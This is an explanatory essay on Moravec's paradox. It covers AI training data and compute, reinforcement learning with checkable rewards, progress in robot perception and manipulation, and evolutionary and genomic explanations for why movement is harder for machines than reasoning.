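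The supply of text is large but limited. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a plausible range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A rough calculation shows how much training compute that can support. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, two to run the model and four to work out the adjustments. A well-known DeepMind study found in 2022 that a model learns most efficiently from about 20 tokens per parameter. So 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters:

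6 × (1.5 × 10^13 parameters) × (3 × 10^14 tokens) = 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP

That is about 50 times the training compute of Grok 4. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, developers would reach that level around the start of 2028, though they can delay this by training on the same text more than once or by using a larger share of their compute for reinforcement learning.

Developers now also pay for knowledge that nobody had written down. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, bankers and other specialists to write and mark examples for AI developers. In 2025 it said it was paying more than 30,000 contractors a total of over $1.5 million a day, at an average of more than $85 an hour. At that rate, it would pay them about $550 million a year.

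Other firms build training environments, which are practice versions of software such as an online shop or an accounting system. A model attempts a task there, and a program checks whether it succeeded. The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year.

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check line by line. Mathematicians, largely as volunteers, have built its main library, mathlib, which had more than 200,000 theorems from hundreds of contributors by 2025. Every theorem in it has passed the check, and a model can use any of them in a new proof.

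### From a right answer to a better model

A problem with a checkable answer, one that a program can quickly and reliably mark right or wrong, can train a model many times over. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and two end with the correct answer. A program gives those two a reward of 1 and the others 0. It then compares each reward *r* with the average *m* of the eight, and divides by their standard deviation *s*, which measures how much they vary:

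score = (r − m) / s

Here *m* is 0.25 and *s* is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these scores. The process then repeats with other problems. Nobody has to mark the intermediate steps. Correct working becomes more common because it leads to correct answers more often.

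If all eight attempts fail, the rewards are all the same, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The model must therefore already be able to solve some problems by luck, an ability it gets from predicting text. This is partly why the method worked much better once the starting models were good enough. DeepSeek applied it to V3 to make R1-Zero, and the score on the AIME mathematics contest rose from about 16% to 78%. The same training left R1-Zero worse at writing and open-ended questions, and DeepSeek needed several more rounds, some using written examples, to produce its finished model, R1.

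### Why a legal argument is harder to learn from

A model could write a million legal arguments, but no program can immediately tell which are good. *AI as Normal Technology* suggests that this may be what limits machine reasoning, and that it explains why legal reasoning can't improve the way chess programs did. A court might not rule on an argument for a year, and its decision would also depend on the evidence, the judge and the other side's lawyers. Nobody can rerun the case with a different argument.

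Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, uses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's idea of "open texture" to describe a further difficulty in law. In Hart's example, a rule bans vehicles from a park. It plainly covers cars, but people can reasonably disagree about bicycles or a child's toy car. Li argues that AI can help when information is missing but not when people interpret the same information differently, and expects this to remain true however good models become.

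That conclusion is too strong. Li argues from social theory, without experiments, and lawyers who disagree about hard cases can still agree that an argument is bad. Programs can check parts of a legal argument, such as whether the cited cases exist and the quotations are accurate. For the rest, developers can ask experts to write a list of criteria and have another model apply it. OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical advice, uses 48,562 criteria written by 262 doctors for 5,000 conversations. Developers can also use such lists to train models.

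Graders of this kind give a weaker signal. Suppose one grader marks 10% of answers wrongly and a second marks 40% wrongly. With the first, good answers pass 90% of the time and bad ones 10%, a gap of 0.8. With the second, the rates are 60% and 40%, a gap of only 0.2. The number of marks needed to tell good answers from bad is proportional to the variance of the marks divided by the square of the gap. This ratio is 0.09/0.64, or about 0.14, for the better grader and 0.24/0.04, or 6, for the worse one, so the worse grader has to give about 43 times as many marks.

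More grading can make up for graders' random mistakes but not their consistent ones. If a grader prefers confident writing, the model learns to write confidently whether or not it is right. Proof checkers rarely have this problem, although someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs, which usually helped at first but later held them back. As computers became cheaper, methods that could use more computation, mainly search and learning, overtook these programs. He gave chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples, and concluded that such general methods are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin."

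Moravec had noticed something similar in 1998. He wrote that careful hand-made programs were best on slow computers, but that programs running at around 100 MIPS had so many adjustable settings that learning could set them better than "overburdened programmers" could. One of his examples was Sphinx II, a speech recogniser made at Carnegie Mellon that learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers.

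The pizza example suggests instead that people still supplied the knowledge, but by talking rather than programming. Rodney Brooks made a related argument in "A Better Lesson", his 2019 reply to Sutton. He pointed out that people had designed the structure of successful image-recognition networks so that they could recognise an object anywhere in a picture, and had also collected the huge sets of labelled images used to train them. The table shows how human contributions have changed.

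| System | What people supplied | What judged the result |
|---|---|---|
| STRIPS | Lists of what each action requires and changes | A comparison of the listed facts with the goal |
| Deep Blue | The rules, 8,000 features, openings and endgames | The rules of chess |
| AlphaZero | The rules | The rules of chess |
| Cyc | Tens of millions of statements | Lenat's staff |
| Reasoning models | Trillions of tokens of text, expert examples, problems | Answer keys, tests, proof checkers, human and AI graders |

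AlphaZero is the clearest case for Sutton's argument, because people gave it only the rules and computation replaced everything the grandmasters had contributed to Deep Blue. Deep Blue fits his argument less well than he suggested, because its designers spent the year before the rematch adding chess knowledge with help from grandmasters. Language models support him on method, since attempts to write common sense down as rules had little success, but more computation would not have produced them without text written by people.

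Sutton has accepted part of this. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models use enormous amounts of computation but also contain a great deal of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If he is right, the dependence on human text is temporary. For now, general methods have replaced hand-written rules in open domains and have made the other things people supply, text and ways to check answers, more valuable.

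### Inputs that AI makes for itself

AI systems have begun to supply some of these contributions. DeepSeek used R1 to write about 800,000 worked examples, then used them to train smaller models to reason. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which proves theorems in Lean, needed far more formal problems than people had written, so a language model translated about a million mathematics problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations were wrong, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the mistranslated statements, and Lean checked the results. In 2024 AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal.

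A 2025 experiment called Absolute Zero came closer to AlphaZero's self-play. A language model invented small programming puzzles, tried to solve them and learned from the results, while an ordinary program ran the code and checked the answers. The researchers gave it no training problems written by people, yet it improved at mathematics as well as programming. But the model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text before the experiment began.

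Training on unchecked model output is riskier. A 2024 study in *Nature* by Ilia Shumailov and his colleagues found that when each generation of models learned only from the previous generation's text, rare facts disappeared and the text eventually became nonsense. Mixing in human text or removing bad examples can prevent this, so the quality of AI-made data depends on how well developers can check it. Lean can check any proof, but deciding what is worth testing still takes judgement.

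## How hard perception and movement have proved

Programs trained on examples that people had labelled could recognise photographs and speech about a decade before programs could reason in ordinary language, the reverse of the order Moravec's paradox predicts. Movement has fitted the paradox better. Cars now drive themselves in many cities and walking robots rarely fall, but as of late 2026 no robot reliably does household chores.

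### Photographs and speech

In 2007 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues began building ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. About 49,000 people, hired online, sorted some 14 million pictures into categories. From 2010 researchers held a yearly contest in which a program had five guesses to identify the main object in each photograph from 1,000 categories.

Most early entries looked for visual features that engineers had designed by hand. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, entered a neural network that learned its own features from 1.2 million of the pictures. All five of its guesses were wrong for 15.3% of photographs, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games, which could have performed at most about 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP in that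 time. Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4 is about 300 million times higher.

By 2015 the best networks had an error rate below 4% on the ImageNet image-recognition test. Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, got 5.1% wrong after practising. The comparison favours the networks, because the categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog, which few people can tell apart.

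Speech recognition improved at the same time and for the same reasons. In 2011 Microsoft researchers used a neural network to cut the share of wrong words in transcripts of telephone conversations from 27% to 18.5%. In 2016 Microsoft reported 5.9%, the same error rate as the professional transcribers it had tested.

Seeing involves more than naming objects, however. In *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026), the software engineer Steve Newman describes several other visual tasks that he considers unsolved. In a crowded scene, a robot has to pick out the right object, work out where to grasp it without knocking anything over, and judge where it can safely put its feet. A one-year-old can do most of this roughly, so Moravec's comparison with infants has held up better for these tasks than for recognising objects.

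### Driving

Driving depends heavily on perception but needs little skill in movement. A car has a steering wheel, an accelerator and a brake, and the driver's main task is to keep the car from hitting anything.

In 1995 a Mercedes fitted out by the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns travelled from Munich to Denmark and back, steering itself for about 95% of the way. Progress towards cars that needed no human driver was slow. In 2004 the US military research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across 240 kilometres of desert, and the best entry covered 12 kilometres. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year. In 2009 Google started the project that became Waymo. In October 2020, 25 years after Dickmanns's trip, Waymo opened a service without human drivers to the public in Phoenix, Arizona.

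Much of the delay came from rare events. If a hazard turns up once in 100,000 miles, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year meets it about once a decade, and usually copes by using general knowledge of how people, animals and objects behave. A program without that knowledge needs examples or a special rule, and engineers have to drive enormous distances to find the hazards they have missed.

Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counts 14 cities where Waymo offers a public service. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, gives figures from the state regulator. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. From July to September, its cars drove 33.3 million miles there and had 201 collisions, or 6.0 per million miles. The regulator counts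 any contact, however slight, so this rate isn't comparable with police statistics for human drivers. At that rate, a typical ride of 4.25 miles has about a 1 in 39,000 chance of a collision.

The cars still depend on people. Waymo's remote staff helped a stopped car 161,824 times in those three months, about once every 200 miles. The company also kept its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026. Even so, machines now drive commercially on a large scale, a sensorimotor skill that a teenager learns in perhaps fifty hours of practice. Waymo's cars cover more miles in three months in one state than a person could drive in many lifetimes.

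### From a picture to a movement

Handling objects is harder to automate because they can move, bend, slip or break when the robot touches them. Most recent systems for handling objects are *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into commands for the robot's motors.

A well-documented example is π0 (pronounced "pi-zero"), which the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence introduced in October 2024. It has about 3.3 billion parameters and works in a repeating cycle:

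1. Up to three cameras, usually one facing the scene and one on each wrist, take a picture. The model divides each picture into 256 patches and treats each patch as a token.
2. The model reads these tokens along with the instruction, such as "fold the shirt", and the current angles of the robot's joints. This part of the network, about 3 billion parameters, had already learned from pictures and text on the web.
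3. A smaller part, of about 300 million parameters, produces the next 50 commands, each a list of target positions for the joints.
4. A two-armed robot carries out 50 commands a second. After about half a second the model takes new pictures and plans again, so it never uses the second half of its plan.

Training uses recordings of people operating robots by remote control. Simply learning the average of their movements would fail. If half the operators reached round a cup to the left and half to the right, the average movement would go straight into the cup. Physical Intelligence therefore trains the model to turn random numbers into sensible movements. In training, a program mixes a recorded movement *a* with random noise ε:

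x = τa + (1 − τ)ε

Here τ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much of the mixture is real movement. The network receives *x* and learns to predict the difference a − ε, which is the direction from the noise to the movement. To produce a movement, it starts from pure noise and takes ten small steps in the direction it predicts. If a joint's random starting value is 0.8 and the right position is 0.3, the difference is −0.5, and ten steps of −0.05 bring the joint to 0.3. Different random starts can lead to the left or right of the cup, but rarely to the middle.

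One cycle takes 73 milliseconds on an RTX 4090, the gaming card that Byrnes thought could probably run a human-level mind. Other developers divide the work between a slow network and a fast one. Helix, which the humanoid robot company Figure introduced in February 2025, has a 7-billion-parameter model that interprets the scene seven to nine times a second and an 80-million-parameter network that sends 200 commands a second. Both run on low-power chips inside the robot. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a similar division at Google DeepMind, where a reasoning model plans tasks that last several minutes and a second model moves the robot. A smaller version runs on the robot, for places without a fast network connection. It can usually adapt to a new two-armed robot from fewer than 200 examples.

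### Videos and tests

Videos are a poor guide to how well these models work. As Newman points out, a company may show the one success in a hundred attempts, arrange the scene to avoid difficulties, or edit out the pauses. A person may also be controlling the robot. In January 2024 a Stanford robot called Mobile ALOHA became famous for videos of it cooking a meal, but a researcher was moving its arms for much of the footage. When Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried Neo, a $20,000 home robot made by 1X, in October 2025, a 1X employee controlled it remotely for every chore. Neo took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

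Athletic feats can also mislead. Speakers at a conference covered by Fortune (2025) warned that robots able to do backflips often struggle to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water. Newman watched a handful of videos from the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games, where companies cannot choose which attempts the public sees. He saw some impressive feats and many spectacular failures, but little that addressed the difficulties on his list.

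Training in simulation probably explains much of the gap between acrobatics and chores. Joydeep Biswas, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, told AIhub (2026) that most modern humanoids walk using controllers that learned in simulation. A simulated robot learning to walk or do a backflip can fall millions of times without damage, and a program can tell immediately whether it fell. Simulating a wet sponge or a shirt is much harder, and so is scoring whether a pan is clean.

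To test whether robots could do useful work, Benjie Holson, a roboticist at Robust AI, published 15 household challenges in September 2025, including turning a sock inside out, spreading peanut butter and opening a door with a key. His rules let a robot take ten times as long as a person. He expected the hardest challenges to remain unsolved for a year or more, but Physical Intelligence's robots completed 11 of the 15 within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

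A robot that can complete a task once may still fail at it often. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52%. The company had further trained a later model, π0.6, on new demonstrations of each task, under nine hours for most. It also trained a model that had learned from pictures and text, but had no earlier robot training, on the same demonstrations. That model never succeeded and got through only 9% of a task on average, against 72% for π0.6. General experience of moving robots therefore mattered a great deal, even though none of it came from these tasks. Holson warned that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robots fail.

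*Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure tested how well skills carry over to new places by having robots running Helix 2.5 tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes they had never seen. They finished the whole task in 56% of trials. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026, and a Chinese news report, *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026), gives its success rate on a Mercedes production line as 96%. The model closed a toolbox lid 93% of the time, a task its predecessor had never managed, but swept rubbish into a dustpan only 52% of the time.

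General-purpose language models have also begun to control robots, usually by writing code that moves them. In November 2026, two language models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, took the first two places in the ranking of robot controllers in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which covers many tests. They placed ahead of every model designed for robots. On five of those tests, the best controller succeeded at least 80% of the time on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier. In the year before that, that share had risen by only eight percentage points. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it has some interest in the subject seeming urgent, but a language model also ranks first among 13 systems on *WorldLeague* (2026), a set of 60 simulated tasks.

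| System | Test | Tasks or trials fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Handling parts on one Mercedes line | 96% |
| Helix 2.5 | Three kinds of chore in 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% |
| π0.6 | Holson's household tasks, after training on each | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60 varied tasks in simulation (*WorldLeague*) | 22% |
| Best language model | Hardest tasks for real robots in one test set (Playground) | 10% |

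The tests differ too much to rank the systems by this table. But the highest figure comes from the most controlled setting, as was also true of reasoning programs that worked only in closed domains.

### The shortage of data

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years, or 876 million hours, to read the text that language models learn from. Physical Intelligence trained π0 on a little over 10,000 hours of robot data, nearly 90,000 times less.

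The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because an hour of video and joint positions contains far more data than an hour of reading, though much of it is repetitive. Robot models also start with what they have learned from text and pictures. Nobody knows how many robot-hours would be enough, though a child becomes good with its hands in a few years.

Still, robot data is in short supply, and collecting more is slow because robots work in real time. A program can run a million copies of a coding exercise at once, each starting from the same files. Irpan (2024), who worked on robots at Google, contrasts code, which anyone can replicate perfectly, with the physical world, which is messy and hard to repeat. Holson estimates that each step towards working in more varied conditions takes about ten times as much data.

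Developers are trying several ways around this. Figure pays people to film themselves doing chores. Koetsier's *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (2026) reports that the company plans to spend a billion dollars on this in a year. At $20 an hour, that would buy at most 50 million hours, far short of Goldberg's 876 million. But the recordings seem to work. Figure's robots finished 56% of the trials in unfamiliar homes with them and 9% without them, which is the best evidence so far that missing data was holding robots back and that some of it can come from people. Skills also carry over between robots. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) reports that the company's π0.7 model folded clothes with two industrial arms after seeing folding demonstrations only on smaller, hobby-grade ones.

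Goldberg's own answer, discussed in *Solving Robotics’ Hardest Problems* (2025), is a "flywheel" in which engineers use conventional methods to make a robot good enough to sell, and it then gathers data as it works. Once this starts, data could accumulate quickly. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) cites a projection that manufacturers will ship 82,000 humanoids in 2026. If each recorded ten useful hours a day, together they would reach 876 million hours in about three years. But customers will keep robots busy for ten hours a day only if the robots are already useful.

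In The Investor's Podcast's *The Real Robotics Timeline w/ Ken Goldberg*, Goldberg also doubted that progress in language would carry over to robots. The November 2026 rankings are evidence against his view. Playground found that a model's coding skill had mostly predicted its skill with robots, but the two newest leading models do far better with robots than their coding scores suggest. Playground believes their developers trained them specifically for robots, though its data cannot confirm this.

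### Hands and touch

A human hand has roughly two dozen independent ways of moving and about 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands have more joints than that, according to Newman, and some have thousands of sensors in a fingertip. None combines these features with the strength and durability of a human hand, and the tiny sensors wear out under heavy use.

Brooks's case against today's humanoids centres on touch. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he pointed out that roboticists have struggled with handling objects since Heinrich Ernst built a computer-controlled hand at MIT in 1961. He argued that companies training robots on video are collecting the wrong data, because video doesn't record what the hand feels. He cited an experiment from the laboratory of the Swedish neuroscientist Roland Johansson, in which a person took about seven seconds to pick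 up and light a match, and roughly four times as long after an anaesthetic had numbed the fingertips. Brooks also argued that neural networks for speech and images succeeded partly because engineers had spent decades learning how to record and prepare sound and pictures, which they have not done for touch.

The best reply to Brooks's argument is that robots without touch have done more than it implies they should. Holson himself had assumed that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would need force sensors, then learned that Physical Intelligence's robots have none. Instead, cameras on their wrists, close to the fingers, show the knife bending and the bread squashing as the robot presses down, and the model can judge the force from that.

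But Brooks's argument concerns human-level dexterity, and robots that succeed half the time and take up to ten times as long as a person have not refuted it. The person with numb fingers also lit the match eventually. Cameras also can't help a robot find a key at the bottom of a pocket. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson compares robots to someone with the dexterity of a three-year-old and "the patience of a computer". His harder second set of tasks includes catching a thrown egg, where patience does not help. The company's robots had also left some of the first set undone. They could not hang up a dress shirt, for example, because their grippers were too wide to fit inside the sleeve, and more training would not change that.

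### Reliability, safety and cost

A robot that is right 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day, as Rachman and colleagues point out. The problem is worse in long chores, where every step has to go right. Suppose that making a bed takes ten steps, all equally likely to go wrong. A robot that finishes 56% of beds then gets each step right about 94% of the time. To finish 99% of them, it would have to get each step right 99.9% of the time, which means making about 56 times fewer mistakes per step.

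Language models also make mistakes, but a user can often read the answer and discard it, or a program can test it, whereas a robot that breaks a glass cannot undo the damage. The development of self-driving cars suggests how long this last stage of making robots reliable can take, although mistakes matter much less in folding laundry than in driving.

Safety restricts the design of the robot as well as its software. A humanoid uses a lot of energy to stay upright, and when it stumbles it throws a leg forward fast enough to hurt somebody. If it loses power, it falls over. Holson prefers a wheeled base with arms, which avoids these problems but cannot climb stairs. Robots can also stop when someone comes close, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the company's version of this feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". About 5 million industrial robots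 are already in use, but most repeat fixed movements and do not need to judge what is happening around them.

On the hardest real-robot tasks in Playground's index, the best language model uses about $115 of tokens and 30 minutes for each task it completes, including failed attempts. With one success in ten, a single attempt takes about three minutes and costs $11.50, or $230 an hour, excluding the cost of the robot.

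### Does movement take more computation than reasoning?

At the level machines have reached, the computing claim is wrong about recognising objects, which takes far less computation than writing a paragraph. Controlling a robot takes an amount closer to that of writing. In each cycle, the robot-control model π0 processes about 800 tokens, nearly all of them image patches, with a network of about 3 billion parameters. At two FLOP per parameter per token, that takes about 5 × 10^12 FLOP. Generating the movement commands adds less than a tenth of that. At two cycles per second, the total is about 10^13 FLOP per second.

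A language model with GPT-4o's assumed 100 billion active parameters also does 10^13 FLOP per second if it writes 50 tokens a second. π0 is about 30 times smaller, but it has to keep processing new camera images, so controlling a robot takes about as much computation per second as writing text. This supports neither the claim that perception and movement need far more computation than reasoning nor the claim that robots need almost none. The rate is a tenth of Moravec's estimate for a whole brain, which he based on the retina, and 10,000 times what he thought in 1991 the first general-purpose robots would need.

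Comparing the computation used by language models and robot programs is unfair because they are not equally good at their tasks. Language models now prove theorems that mathematicians could not, while π0 and its successors are clumsier than a child. A fair test would compare programs that match people at each kind of task. No robot program does so, and one that did might need far more than 10^13 FLOP per second.

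Robot models may also be small for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the work. A robot needs its next commands before it runs out of old ones, which for π0 means within half a second. A model with 100 billion parameters would not fit in the memory of an RTX 4090, and a larger computer on the robot would drain its battery. Developers can run the model in a data centre, as Physical Intelligence offers to do for its customers in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), but then the robot depends on a network connection.

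The language models at the top of Playground's index use far more computation than π0. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip running at a tenth of its top speed, $11.50 buys about 4 × 10^18 FLOP. Running π0 for three minutes takes 1.8 × 10^15. The language model may use up to 2,000 times as much computation per attempt, though the true figure is lower because the price of tokens also covers profit and development. This is some evidence that better control of robots takes more computation. But much of the extra computation goes to reasoning about the task and writing code, so it is hard to say whether to attribute it to movement or to reasoning.

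Other evidence suggests that computation is not the main thing robots lack. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a robot computer that went on sale in 2025, can do about 2 × 10^15 very low-precision operations per second, twice the rate that Carlsmith thought probably enough to match the brain. Robots that carry it still fumble. A person operating the same arms and grippers remotely can cook a meal, so the body is not the only limit either. Adding parameters does not always help. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) describes robot controllers that contain no large language model and are given the point where the robot should touch the object instead of an instruction in words. In unfamiliar rooms with unfamiliar objects, they did better than π0.5, a much larger model.

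## Explanations of the pattern: evolution, variation between people and tacit knowledge

Moravec thought machines did worse at perception and movement than at reasoning because natural selection had spent so long making people good at perceiving and moving. His explanation has four premises:

1. The older a skill is, the more natural selection has worked on it.
2. More selection produces a better design.
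3. Better designs are harder for engineers to match.
4. Abstract reasoning is recent.

If all four are true, engineers should match human reasoning before human perception and movement.

In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Zador (2019) wrote that vertebrates emerged about 500 million years ago. The neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, had taken its basic form by 100 million years ago, and modern humans are only a few hundred thousand years old. He concluded that language and reason may be fairly easy to achieve in a machine that already has the abilities of a mouse.

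Recent skills have had little time to improve because selection is slow. Erdil points out that even antibiotic resistance, which can save a bacterium's life, can take hundreds of generations to spread through a laboratory population. Moravec puts the age of abstract thought at 100,000 years, or about 4,000 human generations. If each useful genetic change took 400 generations to spread, ten could have spread one after another, though selection can act on many genes at once.

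### Does a long history make a skill hard to match?

Age is only a rough guide to how much selection a skill has had. In his 1976 *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"*, McCarthy wrote that evolution had apparently spent most of its two billion years on very simple life, perhaps on cells that did not yet reproduce sexually. This barely weakens Moravec's comparison, since 500 million years of vertebrate evolution is still 5,000 times as long as 100,000 years.

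Communication is harder to explain this way, because animals have signalled to each other for a very long time, yet computers exchange data far faster than people can talk. Erdil answers that selection also depends on how valuable a skill is, and that communicating well is of little use to an animal whose companions communicate badly.

A model in Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, shows how much value matters:

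p(t + 1) = p(t) × [1 − α(1 − c)]

Here *p(t)* is the chance that an animal is still alive at time *t*, *c* is the share of occasions on which it acts correctly, and α measures how deadly its mistakes are. Suppose one kind of animal acts correctly 98% of the time and another 50%. If α is 0.01 a day, 99% of the first kind and 86% of the second survive a month. If α is 0.0001, the difference is about 0.14 percentage points, and selection favours the better kind only weakly, no matter how old the skill is.

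Erdil's answer is reasonable, but it makes the explanation hard to test, because nobody has measured how strongly selection acted on most skills. When an old skill turns out to be easy for machines, a defender of the theory can always say that the skill was not very valuable. The example is also weaker than it looks, because sending data quickly is different from holding a conversation, which computers did badly until recently.

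Long selection does not always produce a good design. People have a blind spot in each eye, where the optic nerve passes through the retina. Moravec noted in 1976 that the octopus eye, which evolved separately, has no blind spot because its nerve connects at the back. Vertebrates have kept the blind spot for hundreds of millions of years, presumably because no series of small, useful changes leads from one arrangement to the other. McCarthy made the general point that evolution cannot reach every possible design.

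Moravec's favourite comparison, flight, counts against the premise that good designs are hard to match. Birds and insects had been flying for more than a hundred million years, yet he wrote that people far surpassed them within a few decades of the first aeroplanes. Engineers improved on the abilities they wanted, such as speed and carrying capacity, and ignored others, such as landing on a twig, which aeroplanes still can't do. Designers of household robots have less freedom to ignore abilities, because the robots have to work with objects and rooms designed for human hands.

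The bee is the clearest evidence that an old skill need not take much computation. Moravec wrote that it has about a million nerve cells and that its behaviour is fast but stereotyped. Byrnes's figure of a billion connections and Carlsmith's range for the computation per connection imply that a bee's brain does the equivalent of 10^8 to 10^11 FLOP per second. The robot model π0, which cannot fly between flowers in a wind as a bee can, uses about 10^13, at least 100 times more.

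If anything, long selection should reduce the computation a skill needs, because surplus nerve cells use energy, as Moravec said in 1976. The evolutionary explanation therefore gives a reason to expect that engineers will struggle to find a good program for an old skill, which supports the ordering claim, but no reason to expect that the program will need a great deal of computation. Moravec supported the computing claim with a separate argument, based on the size of the brain areas that serve the senses and muscles.

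### Is reasoning recent, and can it stand alone?

Written algebra is a few thousand years old, but problem-solving is much older. Moravec described a film in which an octopus found a lobster in a corked fishbowl. The octopus probed the bowl, retreated to its lair several times, and finally came out and pulled the cork. He also reported that crows and ravens can judge numbers up to seven without counting, while people can do so only up to three or four. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor some 300 million years ago, and octopuses branched off earlier still, so problem-solving evolved several times.

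The premise that reasoning is recent is true only of formal reasoning. Other kinds of reasoning evolved repeatedly, which gives Moravec some support, because an ability that evolved repeatedly is probably not very hard to reach for an animal that can already see and move.

Formal reasoning may also be more refined than its age suggests. Moravec regarded culture as a faster kind of evolution, in which people exchange ideas, predict which will work and combine the successes. Mathematicians have been improving their notation and methods this way for centuries, so they have had plenty of time to fit algebra to human brains, even if brains have had no time to adapt to algebra.

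Narayanan doubts that reasoning is a separate skill. In AI as Normal Technology, he speculates that it may depend on everything animal brains learned to do over hundreds of millions of years, in which case no machine could learn it without that foundation. Moravec had accepted part of this idea, writing that reasoning is "effective only because it is supported by" older, unconscious knowledge.

*Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes how people, with practice, learn to recognise quickly what they would have concluded by reasoning slowly. A chess master who sees a good move at a glance is using fast pattern recognition, an ability much older than chess. So even chess, the standard example of abstract thought, relies partly on old abilities when people play it.

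Machines have separated reasoning from senses and a body more than Narayanan's suggestion implies. The calculus program of 1961 and EQP, which settled the Robbins conjecture, had no senses, though both worked in closed domains. Language models now reason about everyday life, an open domain, without having a body. Progress has also not followed the order Zador expected. In 2019 he wrote that neural networks could not approach a four-year-old's language, reasoning or common sense, and he proposed aiming for a mouse first. Language models have since surpassed four-year-olds in most of these abilities, while no robot can do everything a mouse does.

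But reasoning may still need a foundation. Language models learned from people who could see and move, and who wrote down much of what they knew about the physical world. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that a machine could in theory learn physical intuition without a body, though a body would make this much easier. It also accepts that text alone conveys some knowledge poorly. Narayanan may be right that reasoning requires the older knowledge, but wrong to suspect that a machine can acquire it only as animals did.

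### What fits in a genome

Erdil's version of the evolutionary explanation rests on his argument that genes cannot carry most of what a brain knows. Each of the genome's 3 billion letters is one of four, which takes two bits, so the whole genome holds 750 megabytes. (Erdil gives 400, which is too low.) His estimate for the strengths of the brain's connections was 100 million megabytes:

100,000,000 / 750 ≈ 133,000

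The brain's connections could therefore hold about 133,000 times as much information as the genome. By contrast, the 302 nerve cells of the tiny worm *C. elegans* have about 91,000 possible connections between them, and its genome holds 200 million bits, enough to list every connection.

Erdil thinks people see and move so well because natural selection gave them excellent methods for learning those skills, as well as eyes and hands suited to them. He expects such methods only for skills that are both old and valuable.

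Zador starts from the same mismatch and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that animals are born with most of their behaviour. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Deer mice dig burrows typical of their species even when foster mothers of another species raise them. Zador does not think any learning method could explain such early competence. He argues that the genome holds compact rules for wiring the brain, and that animals inherit skills through these rules.

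Shuvaev, Zador and two colleagues tested whether this is possible. They took a neural network with about 600,000 parameters that recognises handwritten digits, and tried to use a much smaller network as its genome. The small network received labels for any two units of the large one and predicted the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly, fitted the small one to it, rebuilt the large one from the small one's predictions, and repeated the cycle.

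They ended with about 2,000 parameters, 322 times fewer than in the original network. The large network rebuilt from them got 94% of digits right before any further training, compared with 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing. With 1,038 times fewer parameters than the original, the rebuilt network got 79% right.

So a small genome can't list a brain's connections, but it can pass on a skill. If the human genome could be unpacked as efficiently as the network compressed 322-fold, its 750 megabytes would specify about 240 billion connections. That is only 0.24% of the connections in a human brain, but 240 times as many as a bee has. The real number must be smaller, since the genome also has to build the rest of the body. Recognizing digits is also an easy test, and the inherited skill was narrow. When trained on pictures of clothing, the rebuilt network learned slightly more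 slowly than one that started from random values.

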